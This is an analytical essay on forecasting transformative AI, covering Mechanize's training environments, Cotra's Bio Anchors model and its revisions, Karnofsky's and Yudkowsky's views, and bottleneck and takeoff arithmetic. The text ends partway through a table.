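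A good exercise exposes a real lack of ability. For instance, an agent may settle an ambiguous design question when it should have asked the people affected, or write English text directly into a program that supports several languages. Other failures come from flaws in the exercise. In one of Mechanize's examples, an agent was told to push its work to the main branch. It did so in its own copy of the project, but the grader checked the original and gave it zero. Engineers have to read many attempts to tell whether a failure comes from the agent or the exercise, and they spend most of their time checking and repairing the exercise.

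This is close to what Karnofsky predicted, except that it is largely the engineers themselves, who work with coding agents all day, who discover the weaknesses. Mechanize has about 35 staff, so this knowledge hardly depends on AI being integrated into the economy. AI developers are software companies, so they can also learn by watching models fail at their own staff's work. But they don't run hospitals or shipping lines, so they have to learn about failures there from customers or hired experts.

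The method is also slow. At one task per engineer per week, half a million tasks would occupy about 10,000 engineers for a year, although Mechanize already uses AI for part of the work. Reed takes this as a sign that models now improve one patch at a time and would need a new one for every kind of work. If each task taught only its own skill, he would be right that developers could never write enough. But developers buy these tasks hoping that the skills carry over, in which case they would need far fewer tasks than there are situations.

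Developers can't turn every obstacle into a training exercise. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July 2026 conference talk that the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published in AI as Normal Technology, lists some that remain outside the laboratory. Companies have to connect models to their existing systems, and professionals have to pass on knowledge that they never wrote down. In some fields, regulations forbid the most productive uses of AI. Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories. Owners gained little by just replacing the steam engine with an electric motor, and they took about 40 years to learn how to rearrange the whole building around electric power.

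Another obstacle on his list is reliability. An agent that scores 70% on a test may always succeed on 70% of the tasks, or it may have a 30% chance of failing each one. A company can use the first agent by giving it only the tasks it can do, but the second is nearly useless for unsupervised work. Narayanan's group tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

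Training might still improve reliability, because an exercise can reward consistent success, but it can't change a regulation or get a hospital to reorganise. Learning about such obstacles helps AI spread but doesn't make the next model broader, so it contributes to Karnofsky's loop only by bringing in more revenue.

### The argument that broad ability needs broad use

Some writers think that AI can't become generally capable without this loop, even if AI takes over AI research. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, argue that what models learn from reinforcement learning is narrow because they lack data. They point out that developers had the whole internet to train language models on, but nobody could have trained GPT-4 with only the text available in 1980, however much computation they had. Developers now also lack data on the practical side of most jobs. The founders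 expect models to become more general as training environments become richer and more varied, and eventually to learn from their own successes and failures at work.

Reed argues, more radically, that a model gets good at something only by practising it, and that for most jobs the text on the internet contains commentary and advice but no record of the job itself. He compares training on this text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He tested the idea with Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online, and found that Claude writes well about it but doesn't play it very well. He thinks more efficient learning wouldn't help, because a model can't learn from data that don't exist.

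He also doubts that automated researchers could simulate what is missing. They would need a measure of how good their simulation is, and under Goodhart's law a measure stops being a good one when a developer optimises it hard enough. As evidence, he cites the bug-fixing test SWE-bench, where human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that the automatic graders accepted. If graders are this unreliable in programming, where tests are easy to write, they are probably worse at judging how well a restaurant is managed.

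Reed thinks even a perfect simulator would fail for some work. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that whether a product is good depends on what millions of people turn out to want, which nobody knows until those people have the chance to buy it. This argument is convincing for launching a product or winning an election, but much less so for science, because how a protein folds doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Researchers do need a laboratory to find out whether a design works, but an AI developer can pay for experiments without deploying its models in schools and shops.

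Erdil also mentions real-world data, but he has different reasons for doubting that automated research would suddenly speed everything up. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) argues that AI researchers need both ideas and computation to run experiments, so a million automated researchers would soon be waiting for results. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* illustrates the effect with economists' estimates of how easily capital can replace labour in US manufacturing. If thinking and experiments counted equally at first and could replace each other only as easily as capital and labour can there, unlimited thinking with a fixed supply of experiments would speed up research about fivefold.

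But AI researchers run their experiments on chips, so this bottleneck means they need money and hardware. It doesn't show that they need customers' data. Erdil thinks a broadly automated economy would provide both. He also described his arguments as "not very strong" and gave roughly a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster within a decade without much more hardware.

The Epoch AI article's second argument is about the order in which AI will take over jobs. It lists 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's work and judges that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of them, including only one of the five most important. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing long studies. The article argues that a system able to do all this could already do most ordinary jobs, so AI would be in use throughout the economy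 before it automated science. This is persuasive for medicine, but AI research doesn't require this kind of lab work, so an AI company could automate a larger share of it with models that only use computers.

The Mechanize founders' position contains a tension. In their launch statement, reproduced in *You Better Mechanize*, they said they would build simulated workplaces that capture the full scope of what people do at their jobs, in order to automate the whole economy. If that works, models can acquire broad skills from artificial practice before they enter most workplaces. The founders are committed to the view that broad ability needs broad data. Reed goes further and thinks this data can come only from deployment or from a developer recreating large parts of the economy for itself.

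### The argument that research comes first

The opposing view is that AI companies can automate their own research early, and that the automated researchers will then make AI learn efficiently enough to pick up other jobs quickly. Reed names the AI 2027 forecasters, Dario Amodei and Cotra among those who expect something like this. An AI company already has most of what AI needs to practise research, including code, experiment logs and staff who use the models all day. A program can also check much of the work, such as whether a new training method reaches the same accuracy with less computation.

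Mathematics provides the best evidence that models can reach new results without broad deployment. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026). Kourabi and Patel write that the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad benefited from large amounts of math and programming data. Developers can get such data without having mathematicians as customers.

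These results show that AI can make some kinds of discovery without real-world deployment. This is consistent with Reed's view, which makes an exception for work that consists of text. A written proof is the mathematics itself, just as a written program is the software, and other people can check it without anyone having to sell it. Narayanan also allows that problems like Erdős's may be exceptions to his view that AI is much less creative than people. One environment seller told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities.

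Office work is a harder test for Reed's argument. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing slides for a resort or making a commercial from stock footage. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience helped to write the tasks, and graders compare each model's work with a professional's. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional about 71% of the time, according to Kourabi and Patel. OpenAI reached this level without first taking over those occupations, and Kourabi and Patel attribute much of its recent progress to the data it buys. But the tasks are unusually specific, and the model gets the relevant documents with the instructions, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants and where the documents are.

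Even if Reed is right, the wait for real-world data may be short. Hundreds of millions of people use AI every day, as Parekh notes, and coding agents went from a novelty to a large business within about two years. Narayanan expects the reorganisation of work to take decades, but a developer could start collecting data as soon as the first hospital adopts an agent. Such early adopters may supply enough data for common tasks but far too little for rare ones, like managing an epidemic.

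### How far practice carries over

Before these results, Cotra and Narayanan had discussed in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* what would change their minds. Narayanan argued that agents will often have to learn to handle unusual situations inside real organisations. That limits the speed of progress, because developers have to wait for the data and customers are reluctant to be test subjects. Cotra asked what would happen if models could learn mostly from games, code and simulations and then apply those skills to messier work.

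Narayanan agreed that this would count strongly against his speed limit. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He added that the consequences of mistakes matter as much as data. An agent that writes research reports can be useful despite a few errors because someone reads the report before acting on it, whereas an agent that books the wrong flight has already spent the customer's money.

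Cotra suggested watching whether AI companies let AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money internally. If they did, models would be doing messy work before most of the economy had adopted them. Narayanan said this would substantially change his views. It would show that a single organisation can provide a good deal of the experience models get from deployment, though not quite that deployment is unnecessary, since an AI company is itself a real organisation with budgets and suppliers.

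Cotra also pointed out that outsiders don't know what a model has practised, a problem that also affects METR's time horizons. A developer could measure how far skills carry over by leaving one occupation's exercises and customer records out of training and seeing how much worse the model did at that job. If the model did only slightly worse, the developer could probably do without customers' data for many other jobs.

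## Forecasting from the cost of one training run

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much skills transfer from one kind of training to another, so forecasters have to guess how much long-horizon training a transformative model would need. Cotra gave each possible amount a probability and then worked out when a developer could afford that much training.

### From a cost to a year

Each year, a developer can buy more computation for its largest training run because budgets grow and chips get cheaper. Researchers also find more efficient methods, so training a model of a given ability takes less computation. Under the single-run account, transformative AI arrives in the first year that a developer can afford the computation needed to train it.

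Forecasters often combine these trends into the growth of effective computation. If a budget buys three times as much computation as last year, and new methods make each operation twice as useful, effective computation has grown sixfold. If it grows by a factor g every year, the wait in years is

log(R / C) / log g,

where C is the computation a developer can afford today and R is the amount a transformative model would need with today's methods. If R is a million times C, the wait is six years at tenfold growth and about twenty years at twofold growth.

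Cotra let the growth rate change over time. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists Cotra's main assumptions. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending would then double every two years until 2040. After that it would grow more slowly, up to a limit of 1% of the largest national economy. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Cotra also assumed that better methods would halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, up to a limit, which for short horizons was a hundredfold improvement by 2100.

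If we start from her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a developer could afford about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and 5 × 10³⁰ in 2040. The developer could pay for her median short-horizon run by about 2035. In 2040, the median medium-horizon run would still cost about six times what the developer could afford, and the median long-horizon run about 20,000 times.

### The weights and the result

Cotra considered six hypotheses about how much computation a transformative model would need. Three use the horizon ranges from her cost formula. The others are based on a human lifetime, the human genome and the whole of natural selection.

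| Hypothesis | Median requirement with 2020 methods | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Natural selection | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | None given | 10% |

Cotra considered the long-horizon hypothesis a cautious default because it allows for no shortcuts. She gave medium horizons the most weight. If learning to learn required trials of several months on a naive estimate, she thought substitutes such as human ratings and splitting up tasks could plausibly shorten the effective horizon by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Reaching the short range would mean shortening it by a factor of 100,000 to 1 million. She still gave that a 20% chance, partly because several researchers told her that learning to predict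 what happens next might account for most of the computation used in training.

Cotra also gave less weight to the smallest amounts of computation, because if a transformative model needed no more than AlphaStar, some company would probably have trained one already. She ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime hypothesis and 10% from the short-horizon one. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it needed more computation than natural selection did.

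Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that her model gave a 10% chance that some developer could afford the computation to train transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The median depends mainly on the medium-horizon hypothesis, because 35% of the weight is on hypotheses that require less computation and 35% is on hypotheses that require more.

### What changed in 2022

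Two years later, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. She raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and put it at 60% by 2050.

Her most important reason was that AI might only need to automate AI research at first, which lowered the model size and the horizon she thought necessary. AI research also seemed well suited to short-horizon training. Developers have a lot of code to train on, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it.

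She also gave significant weight to a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, a possibility her original short range had mostly left out. Such a model gets feedback about once per subjective second, compared with a median of 32 seconds for the short range, so it would cost about 32 times less to train. With effective computation growing 3.6-fold a year, that shortens the forecast by 2.7 years. A separate correction to her hardware prices made computation nearly ten times cheaper, which shortens it by another 1.8 years.

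Cotra had changed her mind about what the first transformative model would have to do. She had seen little evidence that long-horizon training was getting cheaper, and her estimate of the cost of learning from year-long trials stayed much the same. Anyone who doubts that automated AI research would quickly lead to automated science has little reason to accept this part of her revision.

Some readers objected to the shape of the new forecast, which implied a yearly probability of 3.75% in the late 2030s but only 1% in the 2040s. A drop makes sense if it comes from slower growth in spending. While budgets are small, companies can multiply them quickly, so each year makes a large new range of computation affordable. Once a single run costs tens of billions of dollars, budgets can't keep growing that fast. But a drop as sharp as Cotra's would be justified only if she knew quite precisely when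 the rapid growth would end.

### Karnofsky's bounds

Bio Anchors leaves out factors that everyone can already see will matter. Karnofsky contrasted it with the work of climate scientists, who try to include every major factor that affects temperature and then produce a best estimate. He therefore used Bio Anchors to set limits on what a reasonable person could believe about when transformative AI will arrive, and combined it with informal judgement about the factors it omits.

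| Transformative AI by | His probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

Under Cotra's assumptions, a developer could afford by 2060 to train a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks where each attempt takes an enormous amount of computation, and by 2100 could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed. Karnofsky said he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. He would normally put that at a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof.

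The upper bound holds if the giant run would work, since developers could always fall back on it. If there are cheaper routes, the bound is still true but could be useless as a forecast. If a few million long attempts on top of text prediction are enough, a forecast based on when developers can afford trillions of long attempts may be decades too late.

Missing data or environments are more serious, because they can make the bound false. A developer with 10³⁸ FLOP of compute can't train a scientist by trial and error unless it also has trillions of research problems and some way to judge the results. If building those took until 2070, a run that became affordable in 2060 would be delayed by ten years, unless a cheaper route was found first. Karnofsky thought the fifteen years to 2036 might be too short to assemble the data and environments for some tasks.

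He was more confident about 2060 partly because companies would have forty years to build AI into the economy, collect data and work on whatever was holding it back, as his integration account describes. His bound therefore uses the computation from Cotra's model but relies on that account for much of what the model leaves out.

Cotra expected the size and direction of her model's error to depend on the date being forecast. Over a few years, she thought it would overestimate the chance of transformative AI, because developers would also need data sets, reliability testing and regulatory approval. Over fifty years, she thought it would underestimate the chance, because somebody would probably have found an entirely different route by then. She ended up treating the result as a rough central estimate.

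### Yudkowsky's attack

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who helped found the field of AI alignment, thought the whole method was mistaken. He argued that the amount of computation the brain uses reveals very little about how much a machine built on different principles would need. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power and predicted human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. Yudkowsky argued that Moravec could have been right about the biology and still not have known what future researchers could do with that much computation.

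He had the same objection to Cotra. He did not believe anyone would build human-level AI by running ten trillion rounds of gradient descent on a model with 300 trillion parameters. If human-level AI came in 2040, researchers would have used a method nobody yet knew, and her parameters might not describe it. If it came in 2025, they might have used a known method, but her model would still have been wrong.

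Yudkowsky also rejected the idea of an upper bound because it assumes that the giant run would work. He suspected that a brain-sized model with GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. He was suspicious of the median date in Cotra's 2020 report, about 2050, because it fit a half-joking law, attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that people always predict strong AI about thirty years ahead.

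Karnofsky replied that Cotra had explicitly allowed for other routes, including methods unrelated to modern machine learning. He accepted that the exact GPT design might not be enough, but thought something fairly close to it was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it. Neural networks had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade, so he saw no good reason to be confident that something else would replace them by 2040.

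On Platt's law, Karnofsky pointed out that his own median was forty years away, while others had used the same report and arrived at fifteen years or less. He also thought Moravec had done rather well in 1988 by forecasting human-level AI for 2010 to 2020. Most people then would have said it was nowhere in sight, and Karnofsky thought Moravec's forecast was closer to the truth if the real date was a few decades later. But he conceded that if someone expected AI sooner for unrelated reasons, Bio Anchors gave them no positive argument for changing their mind.

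Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute on Astral Codex Ten in 2026. He found that the scaling laws had mostly held and that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning, so Cotra's assumption of smooth, measurable progress had done better than Yudkowsky's expectation of a break. Yet Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI sooner than 2050. He had argued that researchers would find something faster if deep learning was going to take that long, but Alexander thought deep learning had succeeded before any faster method appeared.

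Yudkowsky's specific prediction about GPT-3's design is harder to judge. Language models have been scaled up a great deal and have kept improving, but developers have also added reinforcement learning and given models time to reason before answering. Alexander regards the reasoning models of 2024 as a noticeable bend in the trend rather than the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind. A reader who considers them a new method would give Yudkowsky more credit.

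### The number that went wrong

Alexander traced most of Cotra's error to her estimate of how fast effective computation would grow. The forecaster John Crox had compared the assumptions behind Bio Anchors with measurements that Epoch AI made after 2020. Cotra had expected growth of about 3.6-fold a year, but the measured growth was about 10.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

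She was fairly close on spending and chip prices. But she expected better methods to make training only 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was about three times. She also made the smaller mistake of ignoring that developers' training runs were getting longer.

Cotra's main evidence on this point was a study of image recognition. By 2019, researchers needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, or fallen about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers couldn't measure their progress toward one directly and it might depend on solving several separate problems. This adjustment turned out to be in the wrong direction, since even the original rate was too slow. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold depending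 on whether the task is easy or at the frontier of what AI can do, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later criticised her for using single values instead of ranges for algorithmic progress and chip prices. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to the early dates that now look likely, and it would have given them a higher chance with wide ranges for both inputs.

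Alexander reports that Crox got a date of about 2030 when he corrected the inputs to Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Bio Anchors, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research. The faster growth alone moved Davidson's date from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's more debatable estimate of how much research the models of 2024 could already automate.

Other growth assumptions move the date just as far in the opposite direction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Hadshar put their median forecasts into Cotra's model and kept her distribution of requirements. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years and prices to halve every 4.1 years, which moved the model's median to about 2090. But they underestimated spending.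 They expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and Epoch AI's estimates had already passed that figure by 2023.

### How many years the horizon is worth

The dispute over long-horizon training looks enormous when it is expressed as a cost. A horizon of one year makes training about a million times as expensive as a horizon of 32 seconds. In years, the gap depends on how fast effective computation grows:

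log(1,000,000) / log(3.6) ≈ 10.8 years

log(1,000,000) / log(10.7) ≈ 5.8 years.

The table applies both growth rates to Cotra's central estimate of H × 10³⁰ FLOP. It starts from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, roughly the amount OpenAI used for GPT-3, and assumes that growth never slows.

| Horizon | Requirement with 2020 methods | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP | 2035 | 2028 |
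| 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 2041 | 2031 |
| 1 year | 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP | 2046 | 2034 |

With the faster growth rate, a medium horizon gives a date close to Crox's 2030, even without allowing for automated research. The table also shows that correcting the growth rate for the error about algorithmic progress moves the date by 12 years if the horizon is a year long, about as much as switching to the short horizon would at the old rate.

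Astral Codex Ten likewise concludes that the choice of horizon made little difference to the forecast, since the highest and lowest hypotheses roughly cancel out. But part of Alexander's argument confuses two kinds of horizon. He says METR's results rule out the short-horizon hypothesis, because models can already do tasks that take people much longer than a few seconds. METR tests finished models, whereas Cotra's hypothesis is about feedback during training, so METR's results are compatible with a short effective horizon and arguably support it.

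The horizon would matter much more if growth slowed. If budgets stopped growing, methods stopped improving, and only chip prices kept falling at the rate Cotra assumed, a millionfold increase would take fifty years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) warn in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that computation may not keep growing at its current rate through 2030.

The 2034 date in the table is especially sensitive to this. If raw computation grows 3.6-fold a year and better methods supply the rest, the year-long horizon would require a single run of about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. At the hardware prices Cotra used in 2022, extended to 2034, that run would cost around $150 billion. The largest cloud companies together now spend more than that each year, but they spread it over many models and customers. Forecasts that assume long horizons depend on the boom continuing well into the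 2030s, while a slowdown in that decade would matter much less to forecasts that assume short ones.

### Comparing the requirements with real training runs

Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so for several years people could compare Cotra's requirements with the leading models only through outside estimates. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

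In raw computation, 10²⁶ FLOP is 100,000 times less than Cotra's median for short horizons. But she stated her requirements in terms of 2020 methods, and a developer in 2026 gets far more out of each operation. Converting Kaplan's ceiling into 2020 terms requires an estimate of how fast methods have improved. Epoch AI's figure in Crox's comparison was threefold a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated about sixfold. Epoch AI describes the general approach as combining models' scores on many benchmarks with the computation used to train them, then estimating how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from better software.

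The conversion is a rough calculation that neither Kaplan nor Cotra made:

| Yearly gain from better methods | Gain over six years | 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms | Cotra's short-horizon median is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 729-fold | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | About 140 times |
| 6-fold | 46,656-fold | 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | About 2 times |

On the higher estimate, Anthropic already trains models with nearly as much effective computation as Cotra thought a transformative model would need if short horizons were enough. On the lower estimate, Anthropic would reach that amount in about two years at 10.7-fold growth. The medium-horizon median is at least 6,000 times larger than the converted ceiling.

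The result is very sensitive to its inputs. Doubling the yearly gain multiplies the answer by 64, because the difference compounds over six years. Kaplan's ceiling covered only "most" of the models, so the biggest could have exceeded it, and he added that many used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, considered 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a possible figure for Claude Fable 5.0. At sixfold yearly gains, that would put Fable slightly above the short-horizon median.

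The conversion also treats better methods as extra computation. Some gains come from better data, or from training a small model to imitate a larger one, in which case the small model's total leaves out the computation used to train the larger one. Some abilities may also have been impossible to produce with the methods of 2020, however much computation was used. Cotra thought short-horizon training could improve only a hundredfold this century, but even the lower estimate is more than seven times that after six years. Either she badly underestimated the room for improvement, or researchers have been measuring something different from what she meant.

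Still, models that can do about a week of human work on some tasks came from training runs that were at most near the bottom of Cotra's range, as one would expect if most of the necessary skill can be learned from short feedback. These models have not yet transformed the economy or automated most of science, though, and the skills they lack may need longer feedback. A more decisive test will come when developers have clearly passed 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 terms. If AI still can't run research projects by then, the medium-horizon hypothesis will look much stronger.

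### The acceleration of 2026

Growth in effective computation may be changing. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining results of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. It measured each model's log-perplexity, which is lower for models that predict better, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, where Cotra now works. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

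Putting that sevenfold increase straight into the forecasting formula would be a mistake. Suppose log-perplexity falls by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in effective computation. If the earlier decline reflected 10.7-fold yearly growth, the recent decline would imply growth of more than ten millionfold a year. More likely, OpenAI's pretraining had been improving unusually slowly before.

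gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, offers an explanation of this kind. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then scaled up quickly on hardware it already had. On this reading, the steep decline is mostly a one-off catch-up. gw regards this as the default explanation that any other has to beat.

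A lasting acceleration is also possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks more efficient use of computation is a very large part of the speed-up in AI research. If so, developers can keep getting better models without increasing their budgets equally fast, and a forecast based on budgets and chip prices will keep giving dates that are too late.

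Even a lasting acceleration would mainly affect the low-compute end of Cotra's range. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. More efficient pretraining brings a short-horizon model closer, but a developer who needs the results of year-long trials may have to wait nearly as long as before.

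## Forecasting from gradual automation

A developer who can't afford year-long trials can still automate the parts of research that models can learn from quicker feedback. If AI gains abilities piecemeal like this, a forecaster has to estimate what share of the work AI can do at each date, and how much that speeds up the research needed to automate the rest. There is no single threshold whose cost the forecaster could estimate instead.

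### An early forecast in shares of tasks

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, collected 164 complete responses at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They asked when AI would be able to do a given share of all the tasks people are paid for, at least as well as a typical person. They counted tasks instead of jobs because a system might do half of what a lawyer does without replacing any lawyers. Respondents gave separate forecasts for when narrow systems could collectively do that share and when a single broadly capable system could do all of it.

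| Share of tasks | Who does them | Median wait for a 50% chance | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A collection of systems | 10 years | 2028 |
| 90% | A collection of systems | 25 years | 2043 |
| 90% | One broad system | 32.5 years | About 2051 |
| 99% | A collection of systems | 50 years | 2068 |
| 99% | One broad system | 50 years | 2068 |

At 90% of tasks, respondents put the collection seven or eight years ahead of the single system. At 99%, the medians were equal, though a different way of combining the answers still put the collection six years ahead. Respondents seem to have thought that narrow systems could do most tasks by themselves but would have less of an advantage on the last few.

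Respondents also expected that going from 90% to 99% would take another 25 years, as long as everything before it. Fifteen of them thought that at least one of the five milestones would never happen. All the questions were about what would be feasible, so nobody can check the answers just by looking at how much work AI now does.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a project consists of steps that must happen one after another. AI takes over a share f of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and does it s times as fast. People do the rest at their old speed. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

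1 / (1 − f + f/s).

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | No limit |

Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed, while automating the last tenth multiplies it by almost eleven. Making the AI faster hardly helps until people do very little of the work.

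The effect is stronger when the project is AI research, because each gain in speed makes the next one come sooner. Suppose researchers without AI would need twenty years to automate all of their own work, at two years for each tenth. If AI speeds them up according to the formula as it takes over tasks, they finish in about ten years. The first half of the work takes seven and a half of those years, and the last tenth takes about six weeks. The share of automated tasks would climb slowly for years and then jump. Integrating narrow systems can therefore lead to abrupt change even if no single step is decisive.

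The calculation assumes that the last tenth is no harder to automate than the first, but the survey's respondents disagreed. If the last tenth needed ten times as much research, automating it would take about fourteen months, which is still fast. But if AI could never do that tenth, research would stay at about nine times its original speed, however good AI became at everything else.

In The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, Ramani and Wang argue that the hardest tasks to automate will limit growth across the economy. They imagine an economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times as fast but does nothing for construction, the economy may only double in size, because extra opinion pieces can't substitute for buildings. Spending shifts toward whatever AI can't improve. The economist William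 Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s, and it partly explains why televisions have become cheap while health care and education have become expensive.

Ramani and Wang apply the same reasoning to research. If a scientist has to summarise papers and then pipette fluids into test tubes, a machine that can only summarise papers still leaves the scientist to do the pipetting. They also point to work that depends on knowledge nobody has written down, and to sectors such as housing, energy, transport and health care, where regulation and physical processes limit growth. These four sectors make up more than a third of the US economy.

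Their conclusion is about economic growth that keeps accelerating, which is harder to achieve than a single large gain. If people must still do a fixed share of the work, 1 − f, the speed-up in research levels off at 1/(1 − f). But science going fifty times as fast would meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI even if it never got any faster. The size of the share that can't be automated therefore matters more than whether there is one.

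The formula also leaves out the time people spend explaining tasks to AI and checking the results. Counting that time would lower the speed-up. The formula also assumes that a project always needs the same mix of tasks. In practice, a laboratory with almost free analysis and expensive experiments would do much more analysis to get more out of each experiment, which would raise the speed-up.

### Models that combine the two accounts

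*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, also describes two earlier ones, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE (2025). Both divide research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. The forecaster estimates how much effective computation it takes to train AI that can do all of them, and how much less would be enough for 20% of them. AI takes over more tasks as training runs grow. The share it can do, together with the computation available for running AI workers and experiments, determines how much research gets done. That research makes software more efficient, which raises effective computation and lets AI do more of the tasks.

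To turn research into progress, both models borrow an equation from the economics of growth. In its usual form, software efficiency A grows at the rate

c · R^λ / A^β,

where R is the amount of research and c, λ and β are constants. A positive β means that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If AI does all the research, and efficient software lets a company run proportionally more AI researchers, R grows in step with A and the growth rate changes as A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up by itself if λ is larger than β. If λ is smaller, progress slows down unless the company adds hardware.

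The gap in effective computation between 20% and 100% automation largely determines how sudden the change is. If the gap is a factor of 10,000, crossing it would take about 3.9 years at the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured, or 7.2 years at Cotra's 3.6-fold. Automation shortens both times because it speeds up growth along the way.

Davidson and Epoch AI estimated the requirement for full automation with the same brain-based method as Bio Anchors, so their forecasts still depend on how long the training tasks must be. Moving from short to medium horizons raises the requirement about a thousandfold. At the measured growth rate, this would delay both 20% and 100% task automation by about three years, leaving the time between them much the same. The gradual automation in these forecasts also comes from training ever larger AI models. Neither the description of the forecasting models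 nor their main equation involves combining separate narrow systems, so they are closer to the single-run account than their task shares suggest.

The AI Futures Model bases its forecast on a trend rather than on a comparison with the brain. It extends METR's time horizons into the future, and the forecaster guesses how long a horizon would be enough to replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The model then adjusts the trend because computation and staff may grow more slowly, AI will speed up the research, and the horizon may start to double faster. An AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must bend upward at some point for AI to become that good.

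The model's next stage after coding is research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Coding agents soon run short of computation for experiments, so further progress depends on getting more out of each one. Once an AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher, the company no longer needs human researchers. Progress then depends on a comparison much like the one between λ and β. If taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find, each doubling of AI's ability takes less time than the last, which the AI Futures Project calls a "taste-only singularity". In some simulations, superintelligence follows within months, and in others the acceleration fades until the company gets more computation.

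| Model | What sets the requirement | What AI takes over gradually | Date it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
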